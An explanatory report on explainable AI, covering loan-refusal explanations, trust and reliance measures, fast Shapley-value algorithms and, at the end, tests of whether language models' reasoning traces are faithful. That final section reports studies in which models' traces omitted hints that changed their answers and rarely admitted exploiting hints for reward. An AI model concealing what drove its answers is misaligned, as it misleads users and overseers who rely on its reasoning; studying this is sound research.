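# Explanations Shown with Live AI Predictions, and Whether Users Understand and Trust Them

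## What explanations of predictions are and how their effects are measured

An explanation of an AI prediction is anything a system displays with a single prediction to tell the user why the model made it. The model is a program fitted to past data (repaid and unpaid loans, labelled scans, a large body of text) that turns a new input into an output. In most modern models, the steps between input and output are too many and too complex for a person to follow. Research on this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its rise as a formal field to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme to fund explanation methods and the European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR.

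### One refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's model rejecting a loan application from a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. She may see something very different from what the loan officer sees.

The officer's screen might show a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose the model puts the risk of default at 20% for the average applicant and 45% for this one, and the bank refuses anyone above 40%. The attribution splits the 25-point difference among her features: her account balance adds 22 points, her age adds 7, and her income subtracts 4. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, calculates these numbers by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders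 in which features could be added.

The applicant's letter might instead include a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000 and reapply.

The 22 points in the attribution compare this applicant with the average one. They don't show how much she would need to save, or whether saving would help at all, so the attribution is not the same advice in another form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, points out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference group, and give causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

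The counterfactual does answer that, but only for one set of inputs, and people tend to read more into it. The applicant may think that with a raise to $55,000 she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 can't hurt her. Neither follows from the letter. Günther and colleagues trained a small model on German credit records and worked out when one such piece of advice held. Saving 100 marks would win the loan only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account.

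The bank could also show a similar past case, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same figures who stopped paying. Another option is a written rationale, a few sentences in ordinary language, usually from a language model. The officer might read that the applicant's savings are low for her income, so an unexpected bill could lead to missed payments. The officer may also see just the 45%, as a confidence figure. It gives the model's confidence but no reason for the prediction, so it is not strictly an explanation, though it could fill the same place on the screen. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested predicted probabilities alongside written rationales and heat maps.

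US law requires less than any of this. The sample refusal letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), consist largely of a checklist of reasons such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But the reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, so it can't just tick the closest one on the form. The regulation changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects these letters. Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data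 that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most affected the prediction. One way to make it is occlusion, in which software covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Chatbots can offer another kind of explanation, based on the reasoning trace, which is text that many language models generate before they answer. The company running the chatbot often shows users only a summary of the trace. The summary may differ from the trace, which may itself differ from the computation that produced the answer.

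### Where explanations come from and how much they cover

Some explanations, called intrinsic, are part of the model itself. In a short decision tree, for example, the path from "balance under $5,000?" to "refuse" is both the calculation and the explanation. Concept-bottleneck models also provide intrinsic explanations, because they first predict a few features with names people understand and then base the output on those alone. Post hoc explanations come from a separate procedure applied to a model that is already trained. SHAP is one such procedure, and Grad-CAM, a common technique for making heat maps, is another. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most techniques for language models are also post hoc.

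Reasoning traces fit this division poorly. The model generates the trace first, then generates the answer with the trace as part of its input. The trace can therefore affect the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards, but whether it did in a given case has to be tested.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one describes the model's behaviour across many. "Your balance counted most against you" is local. "Balance is the most important factor in our lending model" is global, and it can be true even if a particular applicant fell short because of her age. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that SHAP can supply both kinds, since analysts average its values for single cases to describe the whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says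 that scope and origin vary independently, although most methods in that field, where models read tissue slides, are post hoc and local. Most explanations shown next to live predictions are also post hoc and local.

### Faithfulness, understanding and reliance

Saying that an explanation "works" can mean that it accurately describes the model, that it helps users understand the model, or that it helps them make good use of the prediction. An explanation that meets one of these criteria may not meet the others.

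Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what determined the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, engineers could train a second program on explanations written by humans and use it to generate text about a model's decisions. The text would sound right because the program was trained to imitate human explanations, but that training would not make the text match the model's own calculation. In the paper's worst case, a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

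Afroogh and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model itself. This objection holds for simplified copies of a model, but less clearly for counterfactuals. The statement that $14,000 would have secured the loan can be exactly true of the bank's model, and mislead only by leaving things out.

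Understanding can be perceived or objective. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand the model, typically on a five-point scale. Objective understanding is how well they do on a test, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses two standard tests. In forward simulation, the user sees a new case and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the user changes an entry so that the output flips. Perceived and objective understanding need to be measured separately because self-ratings can be nearly useless for predicting test scores. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the correlations between them were .24 or lower when averaged across conditions. Even a perfect test score doesn't show that a user can spot the model's errors, since a loan officer who can predict every output may not know which ones are wrong.

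Trust is an attitude towards the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user follows the prediction. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two because people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Trust and reliance are related, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

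Designers want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right, so more trust is not better in itself. The same is true of reliance, the behavioural counterpart of trust. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

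### Ten predictions

In a small example of how the measures differ, a model makes ten yes-or-no predictions about loan files, six right and four wrong. (Cohen and colleagues used the same mix, choosing ten puzzles for each group so that the model answered six correctly.) One loan officer accepts all ten predictions, so she scores 60%. Her error recovery rate, the share of wrong predictions that the user replaces with the right answer, is 0 out of 4. A second officer accepts five of the six right predictions and corrects two of the four wrong ones, so he scores 70% and his error recovery rate is 2 out of 4. He still overrelies on the model twice, by accepting wrong predictions, and underrelies once, by rejecting a right one.

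The table adds two more officers for comparison.

| Officer | Right predictions accepted (of 6) | Wrong predictions corrected (of 4) | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Error recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Selective | 5 | 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Doubts the wrong files | 3 | 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

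Average agreement with the model is a poor guide to an officer's accuracy. The selective officer and the one who doubts the wrong files both agree with the model seven times out of ten, but the selective officer is right more than twice as often. With this set of predictions, an officer who agrees 70% of the time could be anywhere from 30% to 90% accurate, depending on which three predictions they reject.

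Accuracy can also rise without users getting any better at telling good predictions from bad. Suppose a display persuades the coin-tossing officer to accept every prediction. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, while error recovery falls from 50% to zero. The gain comes entirely from the model being right more often than wrong, so anything that makes the officer accept more predictions raises accuracy on average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that participants got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

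A trust score can't distinguish the two officers either. The officer who accepts every prediction and the one who accepts them selectively might both rate their trust 4 out of 5 afterwards, and the rating doesn't show which files they questioned. The first officer's trust may even be well calibrated overall. If she knows that the model is right six times in ten, does worse on her own, and lacks the information about individual cases to tell which predictions are right, then her best policy is to accept them all.

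Rejecting a wrong prediction is the same as correcting it only when there are two possible answers. With more, a user can reject the model's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so Cohen and colleagues count a recovery only when the participant reaches the correct solution.

The other is what the user would have done alone. The selective officer accepted five correct predictions, but if he had already reached the same view on all five, the model contributed nothing to them. To find out, experimenters have participants answer first, then show them the prediction and let them change their answer. The first answer, the prediction and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that looks only at the advice and the final answer, and a newer one, from 2023, that considers only the cases where either the user's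 first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. The newer approach measures how often users who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often users who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 had people answer first. This gives a cleaner measurement but is less realistic, since a loan officer usually opens a file with the prediction already on it.

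Errors are also harder to count in lending than in puzzles. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has no record of which refusals were mistakes.

### What explanations might do for reliance

The central aim of DARPA's programme was calibrated trust, on the reasoning that a user who sees the grounds for a prediction can check them. If the attribution shows that a refusal rests on an account balance the officer knows is out of date, she has a reason to overrule that prediction but not the next one. The Stanford HAI article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) gives a clear example, in which a model proposes the exit of a maze and the explanation is its route drawn on the picture. If the route runs through a wall, anyone can see that the answer is wrong, with far less effort than solving the maze would take.

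Critics reply that most explanations give users no way to spot a wrong prediction. A fluent paragraph or a neat bar chart looks much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it encourages users to accept the prediction either way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem because the aim of being believed can conflict with the user's interest in knowing how the model reasons. Some experimental evidence also supports the critics. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, and a substantial part of that increase appeared to come from cases where the prediction was wrong.

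If explanations help users check the model, as hoped, users should accept its predictions at least as often as they would without explanations on the six files it gets right, and less often on the four it gets wrong. If explanations merely persuade, as the objection holds, users should accept its predictions more often on all ten files.

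## Speed benchmarks for computing explanations live

An explanation can help or mislead a loan officer only if it appears before she decides. A prediction takes one run of the model, but a SHAP attribution can take thousands, because SHAP compares the model's predictions when different combinations of features are missing. This can increase latency, the time between a request and its result, from milliseconds to minutes. Researchers have reduced latency with algorithms built for decision trees, second networks that approximate the slow calculation, and models that output attributions and predictions together.

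### Shapley values for a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model uses two features, income and missed payments, and predicts that an applicant has a 60% risk of default. With neither feature, it would predict the average risk, 20%. With only her income, it would predict 30%, and with only her missed payments, 40%. The attribution has to divide the 40-point rise from 20% to 60% between the two features.

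Each feature's effect depends on the order in which the features are added. Income adds 10 points if it comes first, but 20 if it comes after missed payments. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

| Order | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 30 |
| Missed payments first | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

For any number of features, the formula is

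$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of features, S is a subset that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For income, S is either empty or contains the missed payments. Each case covers half the orders, so income gets ½(30 − 20) + ½(60 − 40) = 15.

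*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. First, the baseline and the attributions must sum to the prediction, so a baseline of 20 and attributions of 15 and 25 give a prediction of 60. Second, a feature missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall.

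The proof doesn't specify what "missing" means, and most models can't run if an input such as income is left blank. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes three common solutions. Software can insert a fixed baseline value, or insert the values of many past applicants in turn and average the predictions. For decision trees, it can also weight each branch by the share of training cases that took it. These methods can produce different Shapley values for the same applicant and model, so an "exact" attribution is exact only for the chosen meaning of "missing".

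The computation is slow because of the number of subsets, which doubles with each new feature, since every existing subset can include it or leave it out. Two features have four subsets, and adding a third, age, makes eight. Ten features have 1,024, twenty have more than a million, and thirty have more than a billion. If the software fills in the left-out features with values from 150 past applicants and averages the results, each subset takes 150 predictions.

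### KernelSHAP and its samples

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, works with any model and skips most of the subsets. It turns the calculation into a regression. The software looks for one number per feature such that, for each subset, the baseline plus the numbers for the features in that subset comes as close as possible to v(S). With M features in total, the squared error for each subset gets the weight

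$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

In the loan example, income alone adds 10 points and missed payments alone add 20. The two features' contributions must sum to 40, which leaves 10 points to divide between them. Both one-feature subsets have the same weight in the regression, so the total error is smallest when each feature gets 5 extra points. This again gives 15 for income and 25 for missed payments.

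Very small and very large subsets get the largest weights. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets, so the software makes the regression match those two exactly.

If the regression covers every subset of features, its solution is exactly the Shapley values under the software's definition of a missing feature (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*). In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of subsets. It usually draws them with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and full sets, according to the 2025 paper on the software package *shapr*. For each sampled subset, the software fills in the missing features and runs the model. It then fits the regression to the results.

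Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, compared KernelSHAP with their own faster method on news, census and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per case to match the faster method's accuracy. Pairing each sampled subset of features with its opposite (the features it left out) reduced this to between 250 and 1,000. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every case, so it has to repeat these evaluations for each new applicant.

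### Exact attributions for decision trees

Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes thousands. Their explanations can be computed faster because each leaf, the end point that holds a tree's output, depends only on the features along the path to it. TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and colleagues, was the first fast exact method. It keeps a running count of the feature subsets that reach each point in the tree instead of listing them, but its running time still grows with the square of the tree's depth.

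*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, May 2026) removed most of that dependence on depth. To illustrate how, suppose a very small tree predicts a 60% risk for applicants with both low incomes and missed payments and, for simplicity, 0% for everyone else. Suppose also that two-thirds of past applicants had low incomes, and half of those had missed payments.

If the software has neither feature, it multiplies the leaf's 60% by the share of past applicants who reached it: 60 × ⅔ × ½ = 20. With only the applicant's low income, it leaves out the ⅔ and gets 30. With only the missed payments, it leaves out the ½ and gets 40. With both, it gets 60. These are the numbers from the loan example, where adding income always multiplies the figure by 1.5 and adding missed payments always doubles it.

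Suppose each feature is present with probability p, which Wettenstein and colleagues call the participation probability. A feature with multiplier q then contributes a factor of 1 + (q − 1)p on average. Multiplying these factors along the path gives the path polynomial, which in this example is (1 + 0.5p)(1 + p). If the applicant's answer at a branch leads away from the leaf, that feature's multiplier is 0 and its factor is 1 − p.

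To find income's contribution, the software takes income's own factor out of the polynomial and multiplies what is left by the 10 points that income adds to the baseline. This gives 10(1 + p), which is 10 when the missed payments are never present and 20 when they always are. The Shapley value is the average over all values of p from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \int_0^1 10(1+p)\,dp = 15, \qquad \phi_{\text{missed}} = \int_0^1 20(1+0.5p)\,dp = 25$$

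This works because choosing p at random and then including each of the other features with probability p makes every subset size equally likely, as averaging over all orders does.

When a path has many features, the polynomial is long, and computing its coefficients is slow and prone to rounding errors. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard way to compute integrals, instead takes a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at a few fixed points. In the loan example, one point is enough, since income's expression at p = ½ gives the answer, 10 × 1.5 = 15. Eight points give an exact answer for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features the answer is approximate, but in Wettenstein and colleagues' tests, eight points reached the precision limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic even on very deep trees.

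The program therefore goes through each tree once, keeping eight running products, one for each point. At every branch, it multiplies all eight by the new feature's factor. On the way back up, it adds the results from the two branches and assigns credit to the features. The eight calculations differ only in the value of p, so an ordinary processor can do four of them at a time.

Wettenstein and colleagues timed the method on 12 models, explaining 1,000 cases with each. On a CPU it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was on a small model of California house prices, where both methods took about 3 milliseconds to explain all 1,000 cases. On a version of that model with 1,000 deeper trees, the time fell from 29 seconds to 7.7. TreeSHAP also became numerically unstable on trees more than 32 levels deep, while the new method did not.

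All 12 models were trained with XGBoost, a widely used open-source library for tree ensembles, which has since adopted the method. XGBoost's release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, list it as the new implementation of TreeSHAP, and *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* lists further work on the version for graphics processors (GPUs). The command for requesting attributions stayed the same, so a bank that upgrades the library gets the faster calculation without rewriting its code.

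The speed depends on the branch-share definition of "missing". A known flaw of this definition is that two trees can receive different attributions even if they make the same prediction for every possible applicant. Averaging over past applicants instead produces attributions that don't depend on the tree's layout, but it has usually been much slower.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to models other than trees, wherever a prediction breaks down into products with one factor per feature, as in logistic regression on the odds scale. The user sets a maximum error, and the software calculates beforehand how many integration points will keep the error within that limit. On a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a GPU, while one with a maximum error of one in a million took 0.36 seconds. A live display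 would still have to select a few of the 396,065 values, since no doctor could read them all.

### Networks that imitate the slow calculation

Neural networks don't have leaves and paths to exploit, so Jethani and colleagues proposed training a second network, FastSHAP, to produce the attributions in one pass. Computing thousands of correct Shapley values as training examples would take too long, so FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression error as its training signal.

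Suppose that partway through training, the network gives the loan applicant 12 points for income and 20 for missed payments. The training program picks a random subset of the applicant's features, say income alone, and runs the bank's model on it, which predicts 30%. Adding the network's 12 points for income to the baseline prediction of 20% gives 32%, an error of 2 points. The program adjusts the network to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other applicants and subsets. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the numbers with the lowest total error are the Shapley values.

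A final correction makes the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The network's 12 and 20 sum to 32, but the prediction is 40 points above the baseline, so the software adds half of the missing 8 to each and shows 16 and 24. Jethani and colleagues proved that this step brings the estimates closer to the true values.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. But FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes to train a second network that produces the explanations, so it saves time over KernelSHAP only after about 1,530 images. If the prediction model is retrained, the second network needs retraining too. FastSHAP's speed advantage is much smaller over Grad-CAM, whose heat maps took only 0.38 minutes and needed no second network.

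*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to heart recordings and other signals that change over time. GRAIL gives an attribution to each named part of a heartbeat and to facts such as the patient's age. To treat a part as missing, it generates a plausible replacement, which is slow. GRAIL-FAST is a network trained on GRAIL's attributions. To measure faithfulness, Menadjiev and colleagues replaced each part in turn, then compared the ranking of parts by attribution with their ranking by how much the model's output changed. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

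| Signals | GRAIL: time | GRAIL: faithfulness | GRAIL-FAST: time | GRAIL-FAST: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 12.55 s | 0.828 | 0.035 s | 0.776 |
| Heart recordings with age and sex | 8.61 s | 0.657 | 0.033 s | 0.533 |
| Artificial signals with extra facts | 2.72 s | 0.921 | 0.009 s | 0.694 |
| Artificial signals | 4.53 s | 0.872 | 0.014 s | 0.556 |

The loss is small on the main set of heart recordings and large on the artificial signals. On the recordings with age and sex, the difference was not statistically significant, with only 20 cases. The paper calls two versions GRAIL-FAST. Its main text gives a score of 0.556 for heart recordings, which an appendix attributes to the simpler version.

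That simpler version also shows why adding up correctly is weak evidence of faithfulness. Its attributions added up to the model's output to at least 13 decimal places because the software forces them to. But in one test on artificial signals, its faithfulness score was −0.183, so the parts it ranked highest tended, if anything, to matter less.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a network that estimates attributions without running the bank's model. The researchers trained it on artificial datasets for which they could calculate Shapley values. Given only a table of applicants and the bank model's predictions for them, it outputs likely attributions. An outside auditor could use it on a lender that keeps its model secret.

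However, it can't reliably recover what that particular model did. Suppose salary and tax paid always rise and fall together. A model that uses only salary and another that uses only tax could make identical predictions, so the predictions don't show which factor the bank's model uses. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore describe the estimates as "true to the data" rather than to the model. Across 11 datasets, the estimates' correlation with the Shapley values of one type of model ranged from 0.098 to 0.897. That is too uncertain for a US refusal letter, which must give the factors the lender used.

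### Models that output their own attributions

ShapPFN, which Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, published in March 2026, needs no separate explainer. It belongs to a family of networks that learn from huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The best known is TabPFN. ShapPFN outputs a baseline and one contribution per feature, and its prediction is their sum. (The sum is a raw score that the software converts to a probability, so the contributions are not percentage points.)

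This structure alone doesn't make the contributions Shapley values. For the loan applicant, 15 and 25 produce the right prediction, but so do 40 and 0. Sena and Azevedo therefore added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong predictions:

$$L_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S} w_S\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j - \hat v(S)\Bigr)^2$$

The sum runs over n randomly chosen subsets, φ₀ is the baseline, and w is KernelSHAP's weight. v̂(S) is the network's average prediction after the training program replaces the features outside S with values from random rows of the table. Contributions of 40 and 0 would imply a risk of 60% from income alone, but the network's actual prediction is 30%, so the penalty is large. Even the correct values leave some error, since they give 20 + 15 = 35% instead of 30%, but no other pair that sums to 40 leaves less.

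With the penalty, the contributions accounted for 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's attributions for the same network (an R² of 0.963), compared with 18% for the same architecture without the penalty.

ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 rows, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, across 14 datasets with few features. Three of the datasets account for almost nine-tenths of KernelSHAP's total time. Its median was about 114 seconds, and it took less than four seconds on the quickest datasets. Sena and Azevedo also report a geometric mean, which a few extreme cases distort less, and by that measure ShapPFN was 1,364 times as fast. They left out wider tables because KernelSHAP would have taken too long, so the agreement between the two methods on those tables is untested.

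ShapPFN is somewhat less accurate than TabPFN v2, the best model of its type, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.848 compared with 0.872. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A small version of TabPFN with the same basic design and training data as ShapPFN, but no attributions, also scored 0.848, so the gap seems to come from ShapPFN's smaller base model and not from the attributions. A bank would still have to replace its existing model to use ShapPFN, whereas TreeSHAP and FastSHAP explain the model it already has.

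### What the accuracy scores compare

These benchmarks mostly test whether a fast method agrees with a slow one. Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes the same quantity as TreeSHAP, so the two agree almost perfectly by design. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP run until its estimates converged, and Sena and Azevedo also used KernelSHAP as the reference. GRAIL-FAST's faithfulness score tests the model's behaviour directly, but it depends on how the software generates the replacements.

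The slow methods also have errors. GRAIL's "exact" attributions are estimates from random samples, and in one test their noise was about 14% of the average attribution.

High average agreement can also hide errors that matter to a user. Suppose the correct contributions are 15.2 points for income and 14.9 for account balance, and the fast method swaps them. Overall agreement barely changes, but a screen that shows only the top reason shows the wrong one. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, ShapPFN's R² was 0.958, but its agreement on feature order was only 0.848.

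None of these speed tests measured whether anyone made better decisions. If KernelSHAP's attribution wouldn't help the officer notice a wrong prediction, a close approximation computed in a millisecond won't either. Lundberg and Lee ran user studies for the original SHAP paper, but those measured how well the values matched human intuition, not whether they improved decisions. Menadjiev and colleagues call usefulness to experts the most important question still to address, and plan to run a user study next.

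### Fitting an explanation into a live request

A bank can compute an explanation as part of the request, send it after the prediction, or prepare it in advance. The choice depends on its latency budget, the longest it can let the screen take to fill. Suppose the bank allows 300 milliseconds. If the network connection takes 80, fetching the applicant's records takes 100 and the prediction takes 20, then 100 milliseconds are left for the explanation.

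Dividing the published times by the number of cases gives a rough idea of which methods are fast enough to run live. The tests used different data and machines, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Method and test | Average per case | Slower method in the same test | Work needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP, large house-price model | 7.7 ms | 29 ms (TreeSHAP) | None |
| FastSHAP, photographs | 2.4 ms | 27 s (KernelSHAP) | 694 minutes of training |
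| GRAIL-FAST, heart recordings | 35 ms | 12.6 s (GRAIL) | Training on GRAIL's attributions |
| ShapPFN, small tables | 1.2 ms | 12.2 s (KernelSHAP) | Training on 256,000 artificial datasets |

A single request can take much longer than the average over a batch, so the four fast methods may not fit the latency budget as easily as they appear to. ShapPFN explained 50 rows in 60 milliseconds, but one row alone might take nearly as long. If the house-price test spread its 1,000 cases over 20 processor cores, a single case would take 20 times the average, about 150 milliseconds, and exceed the budget. The first request can be much slower still. In Menadjiev and colleagues' tests, it took an extra 1.6 seconds while the software started up, and they reported medians to keep this delay from distorting the results. A live service would need to run a dummy case before accepting real ones.

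KernelSHAP can be fast enough for live use if the model is fast. At 0.05 milliseconds per model run, 1,200 runs take 60 milliseconds. With a slower model, or with 150 past applicants to average over for every subset, KernelSHAP would far exceed the time limit.

An explanation computed within the request uses the same data and model version as the prediction. In XGBoost, for example, the server can get the explanation by calling the prediction function again on the same row with one option switched on. But a slow explanation delays the prediction, so the bank must set a time limit and decide what the officer sees when the explanation exceeds it.

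The bank can also show the prediction immediately and add the explanation when it is ready. An officer who spends ten minutes on a file loses little by waiting 12 seconds for KernelSHAP, although she may have accepted the prediction by then. If a card payment goes through in under a second, the explanation would arrive too late to affect the outcome. The server must save the applicant's data and the model version when it makes the prediction. Otherwise, if either changes before the explanation is computed, the officer could see an explanation of a different prediction. A refusal letter sent days later can use the same record, and speed hardly matters there.

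Preparing explanations in advance suits existing customers, whose data the bank already holds. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, makes this fast for tree models, even when it averages over past cases. It computed attributions for 3 million rows, with 5 million others as background, in 162 seconds on a CPU. The fastest earlier method needed 44 minutes. The bank could run Woodelf overnight for every customer and look up the results the next day. But it can't prepare an explanation for a new applicant in advance, and a stored explanation goes out of date as soon as the data changes. If a customer deposits $5,000 at noon, the previous night's explanation is based on her old balance, and the bank has to recompute it before showing it to anyone.

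## Tests of whether language models' explanations match their reasoning

Shapley values are mathematically defined, so researchers can check a fast estimate against a slow one, but written explanations have no such reference. If a chatbot gives three reasons for refusing a loan, researchers can find out whether those reasons produced the refusal only by experimenting on the model.

### How the text is produced

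Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A raw reasoning trace, the full text rather than a summary, can therefore affect the answer that follows. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, says that a different model writes the summary and that the answering model never receives it. So, unlike the trace, the summary can't affect the answer.

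When a user asks a model why it refused a loan, the model writes a rationale with reasons that fit the refusal, whether or not they led to it. A different model can also write the rationale. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one DeepSeek model write reasons for another's answers.

In a SHAP narrative, the language model only puts SHAP values into words. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system that lists the name, value and contribution of each feature with the largest SHAP values, such as a living area of 2,090 square feet that adds $16,382.07 to a predicted house price. The system sends this list to GPT-4o with a note on what the prediction model predicts and how to read the numbers. GPT-4o then writes that the living area raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

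A second GPT-4o prompt, the grader, scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness and similarity to sample narratives the user has written. A formula scores the narrative's length. If the scores are too low, the software can show the ordinary SHAP chart instead. People had marked 50 narratives as accurate or inaccurate, and the grader's results matched 48 of those marks.

Giving GPT-4o sample narratives to imitate improved the style, but the average accuracy score fell from 100% of the maximum with no samples to 82% with one and 78% with three or five. Grading errors may explain some of that drop. In related runs, the grader failed every narrative about one set of PDF files, probably because the narratives used phrases such as "larger file size" and the grader had no typical sizes to compare them with.

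### What Claude, GPT and Gemini show

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning trace through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call Claude. For newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the API returns no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary of it. The API may also refuse prompts that try to make the model write its internal reasoning in the answer.

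OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 describes much the same arrangement, with a hidden trace and a summary on request. Palod and colleagues say that Google's products also show what seems to be a summary. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks companies that host the model to return the raw trace by default.

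A loan officer whose software runs on one of these models may therefore see a summary, a rationale or only the answer, depending on what the bank's developers chose. Outside researchers who want to study raw traces mostly have to use downloadable open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Planted hints

To detect when an explanation leaves something out, researchers need to know at least one thing that affected the answer, so they can plant a hint. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very likely caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the professor's opinion appears in the trace, which is unfaithful if it contains only chemistry.

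In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement only slightly before it levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

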